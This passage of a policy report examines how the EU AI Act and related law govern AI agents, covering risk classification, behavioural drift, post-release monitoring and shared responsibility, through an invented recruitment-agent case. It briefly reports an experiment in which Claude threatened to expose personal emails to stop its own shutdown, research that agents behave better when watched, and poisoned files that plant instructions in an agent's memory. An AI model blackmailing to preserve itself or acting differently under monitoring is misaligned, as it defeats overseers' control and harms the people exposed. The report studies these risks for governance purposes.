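# Governing AI agents across jurisdictions: the limits of model-level regulation and the proposals for monitoring after release

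## What AI agents are and what the rules on AI attach to

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through external tools, with limited human approval. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applicants. A typical agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Developers add software that turns some of this text into actions, such as searching a database, making a payment or sending an email.

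The EU AI Act, the best-known AI statute, predates the widespread use of agents. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers modelled much of it on product safety law, under which a manufacturer finishes a product, shows that it conforms to the rules and then sells it. Agents don't fit this process neatly, because their parts often belong to different companies in different countries and what an agent does on a given day depends on all of those parts.

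### How an agent works

A user gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the model proposes a first step. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. The loop continues until the task is complete or the agent stops to ask a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and Claude has no information on the cap, it might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

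Tools are the services the agent can call. Without them, Claude could read the receipt but not file it. Memory carries information from one step or task to the next. Permissions set what the agent may do alone. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar but require approval before it sends invitations. Engineers now call the layer around the model the "harness". *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), from the United Nations University, links the harness's growing importance to the shift from single replies to long-running work.

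Two agents built on the same model can have very different controls, depending on their harnesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the toolkits firms use to build agents. OpenAI's toolkit provides checks on inputs and outputs and a trace of each run, but the deployer has to add enforcement for individual actions. LangGraph, another toolkit, can interrupt a run before or after any step, but has no built-in scheme for who has authority over what.

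A plain chatbot answers and then does nothing until the user types again. The line between chatbots and agents has blurred because newer chatbots also keep memories and run tools. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores a chatbot and a coding agent on the same list of features and finds a difference of degree. The chatbot's loop usually ends within one or a few turns, when the reply arrives, while the coding agent's loop lasts as long as the task. For a regulator, the practical difference is that an agent can act on its own, while a chatbot's bad answer mostly does harm when somebody acts on it.

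It is also hard to predict which actions those will be. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's work on a task as an execution path, a sequence of model calls, tool calls and hand-overs to other agents. The model selects each step during the run, so the same agent may take different paths through the same task. The risk of a step also depends on the steps before it. Sending an email poses little risk after the agent has searched public market data, but it may be a data breach after the agent has queried the payroll database. Even a thousand test runs before release would cover only a sample of the agent's possible paths.

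Memory makes this worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a poisoned attachment, a file in which an attacker has planted instructions. An agent that reads the file, acts on it and keeps it in memory has a lasting fault, whereas a system without memory would start clean the next time.

### Model, system and deployment

A rule on AI can attach to the model, the system or the deployment. The model is the trained network, which one developer may supply to thousands of firms. The system is the product built around the model, with an interface, tools and permissions. An agent is a system in this sense. A deployment is one organisation's use of the system, and each deployment has its own data, settings and staff and affects its own group of people.

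*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why deployment should be considered separately. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. A second round, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", went substantially better in the company's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine. One vending machine is thin evidence about agents in general, but the product was the same in both places, and an assessment done only in Anthropic's offices would have been misleading.

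The EU AI Act treats models and systems as separate legal objects and has no category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) take the view that lawmakers left agents out deliberately, choosing a functional definition of an AI system so that they would not have to rewrite it for each new architecture. The 2026 amendment added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act once, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify products, under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

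### A recruitment agent in five countries

In this invented example, the agent's tasks match those that Nannini and colleagues list for recruitment agents. A Californian company develops a model. An Irish firm builds a recruitment agent on it and sells the agent under its own name. A German employer uses the agent to fill a post and lets it reject applicants without a person checking each case. The agent searches a CV database run from India, ranks the candidates, books interviews through a calendar service in the United States and sends rejections to everyone else, including an applicant who lives in Brazil.

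| Party | Controls | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer, California | Training, built-in refusals, model updates | The text that passes through its servers, if its contract lets it look | What the employer does with the ranking |
| Agent's seller, Ireland | Instructions, scoring method, list of tools, default permissions | Logs of each run, if it hosts the product | How the developer trained the model; the employer's reasons for its criteria |
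| Employer, Germany | Job criteria, permissions, whether a person reviews rejections | The shortlist, the bookings and whatever log the product displays | The inside of the model and of the two outside services |
| CV database operator, India | The records, the search function, access | The query and the records it returned | The purpose of the query and its outcome |
| Calendar operator, United States | The booking service and access to it | Interviews booked | Anyone the agent rejected |
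| Applicant, Brazil | The CV | The rejection email | Nearly everything else, perhaps including the agent's part in it |

Suppose that the Indian database returns the Brazilian CV with the degree field blank, because its software cannot parse Portuguese course titles. The model then scores the candidate below the threshold, and the agent sends the email. The database operator could find the blank field but has no reason to look for it, while the employer, which has a reason to care, sees at most a low score. Tests in California would probably have missed the fault too, since it lies in a database that the model's developer may never have heard of. Contracts could let each party see more, for instance by giving the employer full logs, but the table describes the situation without such terms.

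### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act covers providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). A provider is anyone who develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, according to the definition reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private use. In the example, the Californian company is the provider of the model, the Irish firm is the provider of the system, and the German employer is the deployer.

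The companies that run the calendar and the CV database are tool operators, and the Act does not define a separate role for them. It applies to them mainly through Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs.

The EU AI Act sets two layers of duties for model providers. The first covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many products. Their providers must give information to the firms that build on the models. The second covers systemic-risk models, which are the general-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must also identify, assess and mitigate the large-scale risks that follow from those capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its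 training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk, and it notes that the model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in that decision.

The July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns these duties into concrete steps. Companies may sign it or find another way to comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories with systemic-risk models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must assess other risks only if those risks stem from high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale, a threshold far above one unfair rejection in a hiring round.

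Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Under such a presumption, authorities would take a signatory to satisfy the law unless someone proved otherwise. Gardhouse and colleagues write that compliance with the Code does create one, but the recital is the better authority here.

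The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk under Annex I, which lists regulated products such as medical devices, or under Annex III, which lists eight areas of use. Many agents fall outside both, and the boundary is in dispute. The recruitment agent is an easy case, because Nannini and colleagues place CV screening squarely under point 4(a) of Annex III. Its provider will have to manage risks, keep logs, design for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. After the sale, it must report serious incidents and run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing information on how the product behaves in use.

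Supervision follows the same division. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, supervise most systems. If the Californian company sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. Because an unrelated Irish firm sells this one, national authorities supervise the agent.

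The Omnibus also changed the timetable. The Official Journal published the final text on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. The law firm Cooley compares the old and new dates.

| Applies from | Duties | Affected in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose and systemic-risk models | Californian company |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's enforcement powers; transparency towards people who deal with an AI system | Californian company; Irish firm, if the agent chats with applicants |
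| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk systems under Annex III, including recruitment | Irish firm and German employer |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk systems under Annex I | Nobody |

The German employer therefore has no high-risk duties in December 2026, though data protection law already binds it. It may also avoid those duties after the high-risk rules start to apply, because the amended Article 111(2) covers a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Under Recital 39, a type of system is already on the market once the provider has lawfully sold a single unit. An Irish firm that sells its first agent in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could keep selling it without a conformity assessment. Disputes over what counts as "significant changes" will arise early with agents, since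 their makers often replace the underlying model or add tools. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### The claim under examination

Gardhouse and colleagues use the term "artifact-centric" for regulation that attaches duties to an AI model or system and assesses it mainly before release. They argue that such regulation loses track of what agents do once organisations start using them. In their reading, the AI Act rests on the assumptions that a model or system has clear bounds at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable and that lawmakers can divide responsibility between well-defined roles. They accept that these assumptions may work for many conventional systems but find them brittle for agents.

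Critics often shorten this to a complaint about "model-level" regulation. Anthropic observes that most AI policy discussion centres on the model, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, tools and environment. But the critics frequently object to rules on systems too, and those rules face a different objection. A model-level rule places a duty on a model and its developer, whatever products others later build. The objection is that the developer cannot foresee the tools and setting, as with the blank degree field. A high-risk assessment does cover the finished product, including its tools, but the product's environment can change afterwards. For example, an assessor may examine an agent in January, before the database it uses changes format in March. From here on, this report uses "model-level" only in the narrow sense and treats the two kinds of rule separately, because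 evidence against one may not apply to the other.

Both objections are weaker than they sound when stated briefly. The Code of Practice requires developers to test systemic-risk models with tools attached, as parts of an agent, and Gardhouse and colleagues themselves think that some safeguards work best in the model. Their example is preventing the output of sensitive training data, which would otherwise require every downstream firm to add overlapping safeguards. The Act also continues to apply to systems after they are sold, through duties of post-market monitoring and incident reporting. It is much less certain that such monitoring would ever detect a blank field in an Indian database.

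Because the high-risk duties have not yet begun to apply, no incident in 2026 can show that they have failed in practice. Incidents from this year can show how the model-level duties have performed and suggest where the system rules will fall short.

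## Legal analysis of how an agent's risk is classified

The EU AI Act sorts systems and models into classes that determine which duties apply. Most legal criticism of how the Act handles agents concerns this sorting and relies on the text of the law. The text lets critics work out which events in an agent's lifecycle trigger a duty, but not how often those events happen or how strictly an authority will read a vague phrase. The high-risk duties start only in December 2027, so every claim that they fail for agents is a prediction.

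### The argument against artifact-centric regulation

Gardhouse and colleagues begin with the two tests that trigger the Act's heaviest duties. The test for systems is intended purpose, and the test for models is capability, estimated mainly from the computing power used in training. Both tests apply early and to a discrete object. The provider states a system's purpose before selling it, and a model's main training run ends before its release.

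Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risk depends on its environment, tools and permissions, all of which can change after release for reasons that have little to do with its stated purpose. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that reads email and drafts replies. One customer lets the assistant send replies without review, and a few months later gives it access to their bank account. The assistant can now lose the customer's money, but its legal class stays the same because its purpose is still office help and its model has had no further training. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the framework is "not appropriate for agentic systems", because higher risk does not bring stricter obligations.

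They want regulators to pay attention to the surroundings in which agents act and the contract, tort and financial law that already applies there. That would help with the office assistant, since EU payment law applies to a bank transfer whatever software starts it. They leave the details to future work, so this is more a direction than a proposal. They also mention the US state laws that attach duties to large developers, which avoid the classification problem but leave out smaller firms.

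The label "artifact-centric" fits the rules on models better than the rules on systems. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as including "the specific context and conditions of use". A recruitment agent is high-risk because it is used for hiring, whatever technology it contains. Nannini and colleagues illustrate this with two agents of identical design, which a law based only on the artifact would treat alike. The one that screens CVs faces the full set of high-risk duties, while the one that summarises meeting notes faces only transparency duties.

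So the Act does consider the setting, but it relies on a description the provider writes in advance. The criticism is most convincing for agents like the office assistant, which gain power while their purpose stays the same. It is weaker when a customer gives an agent a new and riskier purpose, because the Act has a rule for that.

### Intended purpose and the Commission's draft guidelines

An agent that can do almost any office task has no single purpose to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether its provider could keep it out of the high-risk class just by describing it modestly, or whether authorities may look at how customers really use it, though they welcome the clarity that the Commission offered on 19 May 2026.

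Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable has to exclude high-risk uses consistently. Otherwise the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or advertising promote it.

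Three hypothetical firms could sell the same office agent and have it classified differently because of the uses each firm promotes or excludes. Alder advertises the agent for any task in the company and excludes nothing, so its agent is high-risk. Birch bans recruitment in its terms of service, but its website shows the agent ranking applicants, so its agent is also high-risk. Cedar's agent is not high-risk, because its manual, contracts and advertising all rule out recruitment and every other high-risk use.

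Cedar's customers may still use the agent to rank applicants. This use is not part of Cedar's intended purpose for the agent, because the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. Instead, under Article 25(1)(c), an employer that repurposes the agent for recruitment becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties.

The Commission's test therefore covers everything a provider publishes about its agent, but not what customers do with it. The provider makes the assessment itself, under the authorities' supervision. For many sellers, the cheapest response will be to copy a list of exclusions into every document. Nannini and colleagues suggest that platforms either restrict the agent's purpose both contractually and technically or design for the most demanding risk class they can foresee. The draft's general principles call for clear and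 coherent limits on paper, but not for a technical block.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission would treat several connected systems as one if the output of each influences decisions, for example where agents supply data to a system that decides. A seller therefore also could not avoid high-risk classification by splitting a recruitment agent into a harmless CV reader and a separate ranking tool. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft as saying that human involvement has no effect on the classification, so having a person approve each rejection would not help either.

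The draft guidelines are not final. The European Commission consulted on them until 23 July 2026. In early September its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the AI Act Service Desk, still described the text as a draft, and the Commission does not seem to have announced a final version since. Even an adopted version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

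The Court may well have to settle the question. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, reached the opposite conclusion a month before the draft appeared. They argue that a general-purpose agent is not high-risk unless its provider aims it specifically at a high-risk use. They cite Article 25(1)(c), which applies when somebody changes the purpose of a general-purpose system not classified as high-risk and the change makes it high-risk. They argue that this rule would be obsolete if all general-purpose systems were high-risk from the start.

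That argument is good against a blanket rule but weaker against the Commission's draft, under which Article 25(1)(c) would still apply to agents like Cedar's. Hacker and Holweg mainly disagree with the Commission about whether an agent is high-risk by default. The Commission would require a provider to exclude high-risk uses to keep its agent out of the high-risk class, while Hacker and Holweg see the exclusions as an extra precaution, though a careful provider will write them either way.

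A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device. But under the EU's earlier medical devices directive, the Court of Justice held that whether a product is a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intention. A general-purpose agent may therefore not become one even if a doctor uses it for diagnosis. Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25(1)(c) should override this and make the agent high-risk under the AI Act. They also ask for an amendment or guidelines to confirm their reading, which suggests that the current text is unclear.

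There is little evidence on how well the risk classes sort real systems, and it is old. In March 2023 appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business use cases and could not clearly classify nearly 40 percent of them. The researchers worked from a draft, more than a year before the final Act appeared and three years before the Commission's guidelines. Their sample was not random, and it predates the spread of agents. The unclear share could be lower today, because later texts have settled some of the doubts, or higher for agents, whose uses are more open-ended. Researchers should repeat the exercise with agents and the current law.

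Some of the Act's outright bans avoid the problem because they don't depend on a declared purpose. Hacker and Holweg put the bans on subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring in this group. They read these bans as covering any system that can generally behave in the banned way, even if neither the provider nor the deployer intended it. Lawmakers were able to write rules that apply regardless of what the provider says about a system, but they did so only for a short list of practices.

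### Compute thresholds

A general-purpose model has no intended purpose, so the Act classifies it by capability. Training compute is a convenient substitute for capability because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. The threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23, as a rough guide to whether a model that generates language is general-purpose.

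Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 further operations. Connecting the same model to a browser, a payment service and a company's files takes no training, so Hacker and Holweg expect most companies that build agents to stay outside the rules on models. Nannini and colleagues note that the one-third figure is not binding and that critics find it both too broad and too narrow.

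This matters because the rules on systems don't always cover the finished agent. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets around the world. A mistake could disable a great many machines, yet the agent fits no category in either high-risk annex. If its model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, the systemic-risk duties normally won't apply either. Hacker and Holweg expect this gap to widen as smaller models improve.

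The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk. But the new duties would fall on the model's developer, even though the company that built the coding agent chose its tools and reach.

Capability is also an imprecise guide to behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues describe agents as "jagged", meaning that they match or beat people at some tasks and fail badly at others. In Anthropic's first vending machine experiment, Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, which the owner could not have predicted from the amount of compute used to train it.

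### Behavioural drift and substantial modification

Behavioural drift is a change in how an agent acts after release, through memory, new tools, updates or new surroundings. The Act's main concept for later change is "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

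Providers can plan for some drift, because Article 43(4) exempts changes in a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The provider of a recruitment agent could state that the agent will remember recruiters' corrections, describe which parts of the ranking these may influence and limit how far scores may move. A meaningful limit is hard to set because an agent's memory often consists of ordinary text, and nobody can say precisely how adding a sentence will affect later decisions.

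The table shows how these rules classify the office assistant and the recruitment agent, assuming that the high-risk duties already apply. As in the earlier example, an Irish firm sells the recruitment agent, which searches a CV database in India.

| Change after release | Possible harm | Result under the classification and modification rules |
|---|---|---|
| An employer starts ranking applicants with the office assistant | Unfair rejections | The purpose changes, and the assistant becomes high-risk |
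| A customer connects the office assistant to its bank account | Lost money | None while the purpose stays the same |
| The Irish firm replaces the recruitment agent's model | Different rankings | A new assessment, if the firm had not planned the change and it affects compliance |
| The recruitment agent's memory fills with recruiters' corrections | Rankings shift slowly | None within documented limits; uncertain beyond them |
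| The Indian database changes its format | Qualified people score low | Probably none, because the database lies outside the system |

The law partly covers the case in the last row. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in their environment, so the Irish firm should have designed the agent to cope with missing data. But although the agent's behaviour has drifted, the agent itself is the same, so the new format probably isn't "a change to an AI system" in the sense of Article 3(23). Without such a change, nobody has to assess the agent again.

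Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". This follows almost directly from those requirements. Articles 9 and 15 require risk management and consistent performance throughout a system's life, and Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications. A provider that can't trace how its agent has changed can't tell whether the agent still meets these requirements or needs a new assessment.

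The conclusion applies only to agents whose drift is untraceable, though, so it would be a mistake to shorten it to "agents cannot comply". A provider could fix the model version, keep dated copies of the memory, record what each tool returned and rerun the same test applications every week. Whether that would make the drift traceable is an engineering question, and Nannini and colleagues worked from legal texts and draft standards. They do not establish how many agents have untraceable drift.

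Hacker and Holweg doubt that recording every step of an agent's decisions is practical, because it may be technically difficult and would take an enormous amount of storage and energy. Article 12 requires a record of events, which is arguably less demanding than recording every step in the model's reasoning. A log of a recruitment agent's searches, scores and emails would be manageable, and it might have been enough to reveal that one university's graduates had suddenly begun to score badly.

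Nannini and colleagues may understate the difficulty in one respect. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy requires a standard for the right answer, which many agent tasks lack. A provider may therefore be able to trace exactly how its agent's rankings have changed since January without knowing whether they have become worse.

The word "currently" also limits the conclusion, because CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are still writing the technical standards for high-risk systems. Providers who follow such a standard gain a presumption of conformity once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Most of the drafts were still confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, so they inferred from the Act what any adequate standard would have to contain. The draft on risk management alone had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration, and CEN and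 CENELEC aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026. If the finished standards settle how a provider should measure and limit drift, the conclusion could be out of date before the high-risk duties begin.

### The case for rules on models

Lawmakers deliberately did not give agents their own category in the Act, and that decision has held up fairly well. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to "adaptiveness after deployment", so it covers agents without naming them. Hacker and Holweg find the wording on autonomy "almost tailor-made for agents", although neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the final text of 2024 was written with today's products in mind. A category written for the agents of 2026 might not last as long.

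The argument that some safeguards work best in the model also applies to dangerous abilities. If a model can help an attacker write malicious software, every agent that runs on it may be able to do the same, unless the model's developer trains it to refuse. The developer usually has more expertise and money than the companies that build agents. Hacker and Holweg think the strongest reason against separate rules for general-purpose agents is that the core of the risk typically comes from the model. The agent directs the model's abilities and adds few of its own.

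The Code of Practice answers part of the complaint about artificial test conditions by having models tested as parts of agents. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, signatories must also consider how the model might learn while in use and whether it might collude with other AI systems. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is not acceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back.

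Such tests can find problems that no single customer would. In a 2025 experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Anthropic placed Claude in a simulated company, with access to the company's email and a broad goal to pursue. Claude read in the emails that management planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information it had found there unless they cancelled the plan. No real customer was involved, and the finding is relevant to every agent that uses the same model and has access to an inbox. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research suggesting that agents may behave better when they expect monitoring, so failing a test is stronger evidence of a problem than passing one is of safety.

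The duties on models also continue after release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is strong evidence that the rules on models are more than a single check before sale. Lawyers whom Soares interviewed disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing, because the Act is product legislation and its concepts assume a product on the market.

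Even on a generous reading, the tests cover only the tools the developer picked, and the duties cover only systemic risks. A developer could meet all of these duties while an agent built on its model sends money to the wrong account.

Risks that arise only when several agents interact are harder to classify. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* lists "techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents" among the required safety measures. But Gardhouse and Oueslati's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that the Code gives no guidance on what such measures would involve when no single output is harmful. It adds that it is unclear whether model providers bear any responsibility for these risks.

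Rules on models therefore suit abilities that a model has wherever it is used, such as writing malicious software. They are poorly suited to harm that comes from connecting the model to a particular system, so the office assistant with access to a bank account needs a different rule.

### Oversight of the layer that coordinates tools and agents

Hacker and Holweg look for that rule in orchestration, the coordination of several agents on one job. Companies increasingly split work between small agents, which are cheaper to build, test and reuse. A coordinating program, often a language model itself, divides the task, chooses an agent for each part, passes files and findings between them and decides when to pause for human input. An error in the coordinator can spread to every agent it directs. Hacker and Holweg argue that testing the parts individually is not enough, because the risk depends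 on how the parts work together in a given setting.

The coordinating program is a sensible place to check for errors. Suppose one agent searches the Indian database, another scores the candidates and a third writes the emails. Each could work as designed while the blank degree field is passed along as if it meant the candidate had no degree. A check in the coordinating program could stop the run when an unusual number of candidates have no degree, even if nobody had anticipated the error.

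In their abstract, Hacker and Holweg call for "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", but in their later legal assessment they find "no major urgency for regulatory reform". They consider a new class of "GPAI agents" (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI), with duties modelled on those for models. Their best example in favour of this class is an agent that evaluates people and that different customers use for hiring, school admissions and medical triage. It would be wasteful for each customer to examine the same agent separately. Another argument for the class is that the software around a model can create risks that the model's developer never assessed.

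They weigh the new class against its cost to small companies and its overlap with other laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, and the EU's product liability rules. They decide against it for now because an agent that independent of its model still seems to them more theoretical than real.

Hacker and Holweg instead propose a modest addition to the Act, a mandatory monitoring protocol for autonomous agents in high-risk settings, with minimum intervals between reviews, a defined scope and written results. The Act already requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but only in general terms, and no person can follow an agent that makes many decisions at once. The protocol could improve the supervision of a recruitment agent without changing its risk class.

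The proposal would do nothing for the paper's own coding agent. That agent is not high-risk and would depend largely on the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations start on 11 December 2027. The proposal also works best where one company runs the coordinating program and can see all of its parts. When agents from separate companies deal with one another directly, there may be no common coordinator to inspect.

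## Legal analysis of who is responsible for an agent

Four companies contributed to the Brazilian applicant's rejection, and each has a reasonable excuse. The German employer trusted the agent's score, and the Irish firm trusted the database. The Indian operator did not know that anyone was hiring, and the Californian developer had never heard of the database.

### The many-hands problem

Philosophers and lawyers speak of a many-hands problem when so many parties share control and knowledge that none of them sees the whole risk or answers for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase in 1980 for decisions by public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She observed that companies write software in teams and build on other people's code, so an injury may have no single culprit. One of her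 examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, weak testing and the manufacturer's confidence in its own product all contributed.

Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability, all of which have returned in the debate about agents: the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the practice of owning software without accepting liability for it.

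Gardhouse and colleagues apply her idea to the AI Act. The Act gives each role its own duties but assumes that a company can manage its risks using what its suppliers disclose. Agents make this assumption harder to defend. Investigators of the Therac-25 could at least list everyone who had worked on the machine. With an agent, two runs of the same task may involve different companies, and an error can pass through several of them before a person sees it.

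### What each company owes under the AI Act

Article 53 requires the Californian developer to give the Irish firm documentation that lets it understand what the model can and cannot do and comply with its own duties. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the detailed list of what this documentation must contain does not explicitly mention bias, which the maker of a recruitment agent needs to know about, though they think a general clause in the same article arguably covers it. They also consider the disclosures not detailed enough for human oversight, because the Irish firm has to help recruiters interpret scores from a model it can't inspect.

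The 2026 amendment helps the Irish firm somewhat. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The final text of Article 25(4) adds AI models to the supplies for which the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement. But the two companies still have to agree on what information is "necessary", and a small firm has little leverage over a developer with thousands of customers.

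The Irish firm has the longest list of duties. Besides managing risks and keeping logs, it must declare how accurate the agent is, tell customers where performance differs between groups of people, and check its data for bias. Under Article 14, it must also design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. A recruiter must be able to notice anomalies, override a score and bring the agent to a safe stop.

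Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for agents. A stop button only helps if somebody knows when to press it, and reversing an action requires an earlier state to return to, but the agent can't unsend a rejection. The Irish firm could avoid this problem by holding every rejection until a recruiter releases it, but the employer bought the agent to save that work.

The German employer's duties are lighter. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with enough authority, keep the logs it controls and monitor the agent. It must suspend the agent if it sees a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. Most private employers don't have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights beforehand, because that duty mainly covers public bodies, private firms that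 provide public services, and credit and insurance decisions.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not carry them out. This seems too pessimistic for simple measures. If the Irish firm's manual tells recruiters to approve every rejection, an employer that skips the approval isn't following the instructions. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their resources for implementing the provider's oversight measures, which suggests that they must implement them. The gap in oversight remains where the instructions are vague, and the Irish firm has a commercial reason to keep them vague, since costly checks make its product less attractive.

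Data protection law is stricter on this point and applies today. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the rules for recruitment agents. The article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Exceptions exist, for instance for decisions necessary to enter into a contract, but even then the person can usually demand human review. An employer that lets an agent reject applicants without human involvement therefore already needs an exception.

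### Tool operators and other companies' agents

The operators of the CV database and the calendar are neither model providers nor system providers, and Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that this may be the hardest part of the many-hands problem. The Act regulates these companies mainly through written agreements under Article 25(4), and a good agreement could have prevented the rejection. The Irish firm could have required notice of any format change and an error message, instead of a blank, whenever the database failed to read a degree.

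The agreement has several weaknesses, however. It is mandatory only for high-risk systems, so the operator of a payment service that an office assistant uses may have no obligations under the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The rule also works best if the provider knows its suppliers in advance, but some agents find tools during a task, and the employer may have connected the calendar itself. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but companies won't have to use them. Whether a European authority could enforce these rules against a company in India depends on the reach of EU law.

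A fault can arise between suppliers even when all of them are regulated providers. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores a patient's predicted risk from an operation. The second uses this score to advise on anaesthesia, and the third uses it to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The fourth allocates beds based partly on the third's warnings.

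The vendor of the first system then updates it with data on newer patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people. The vendor had declared such updates in advance, so this one probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those in its validation tests, and its performance may get worse although nobody has changed it. Each vendor has complied with the law. Schnurr asks how to allocate responsibility in such a case and leaves the answer to future guidance.

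The hospital at least runs all four systems and could keep a joint record. When agents belong to different owners, nobody may be able to. Suppose the applicant also has an agent, which fills in the form and answers questions from the employer's agent. If the employer's agent misinterprets an answer, each side has a log of its own agent's messages, but neither can see how the other's agent interpreted them. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* warns that one agent may treat another's error as fact and act on it irreversibly before any person has reviewed the whole chain.

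It may not even be clear whose agent sent the message. Participants in a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* agreed that people have a very limited ability to tell who is acting and on whose behalf. Technical identifiers could help. Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already report under the Act. This would reveal patterns across many agents, but it would hardly help to reconstruct a single conversation, because companies don't report individual messages.

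### When a customer becomes the provider

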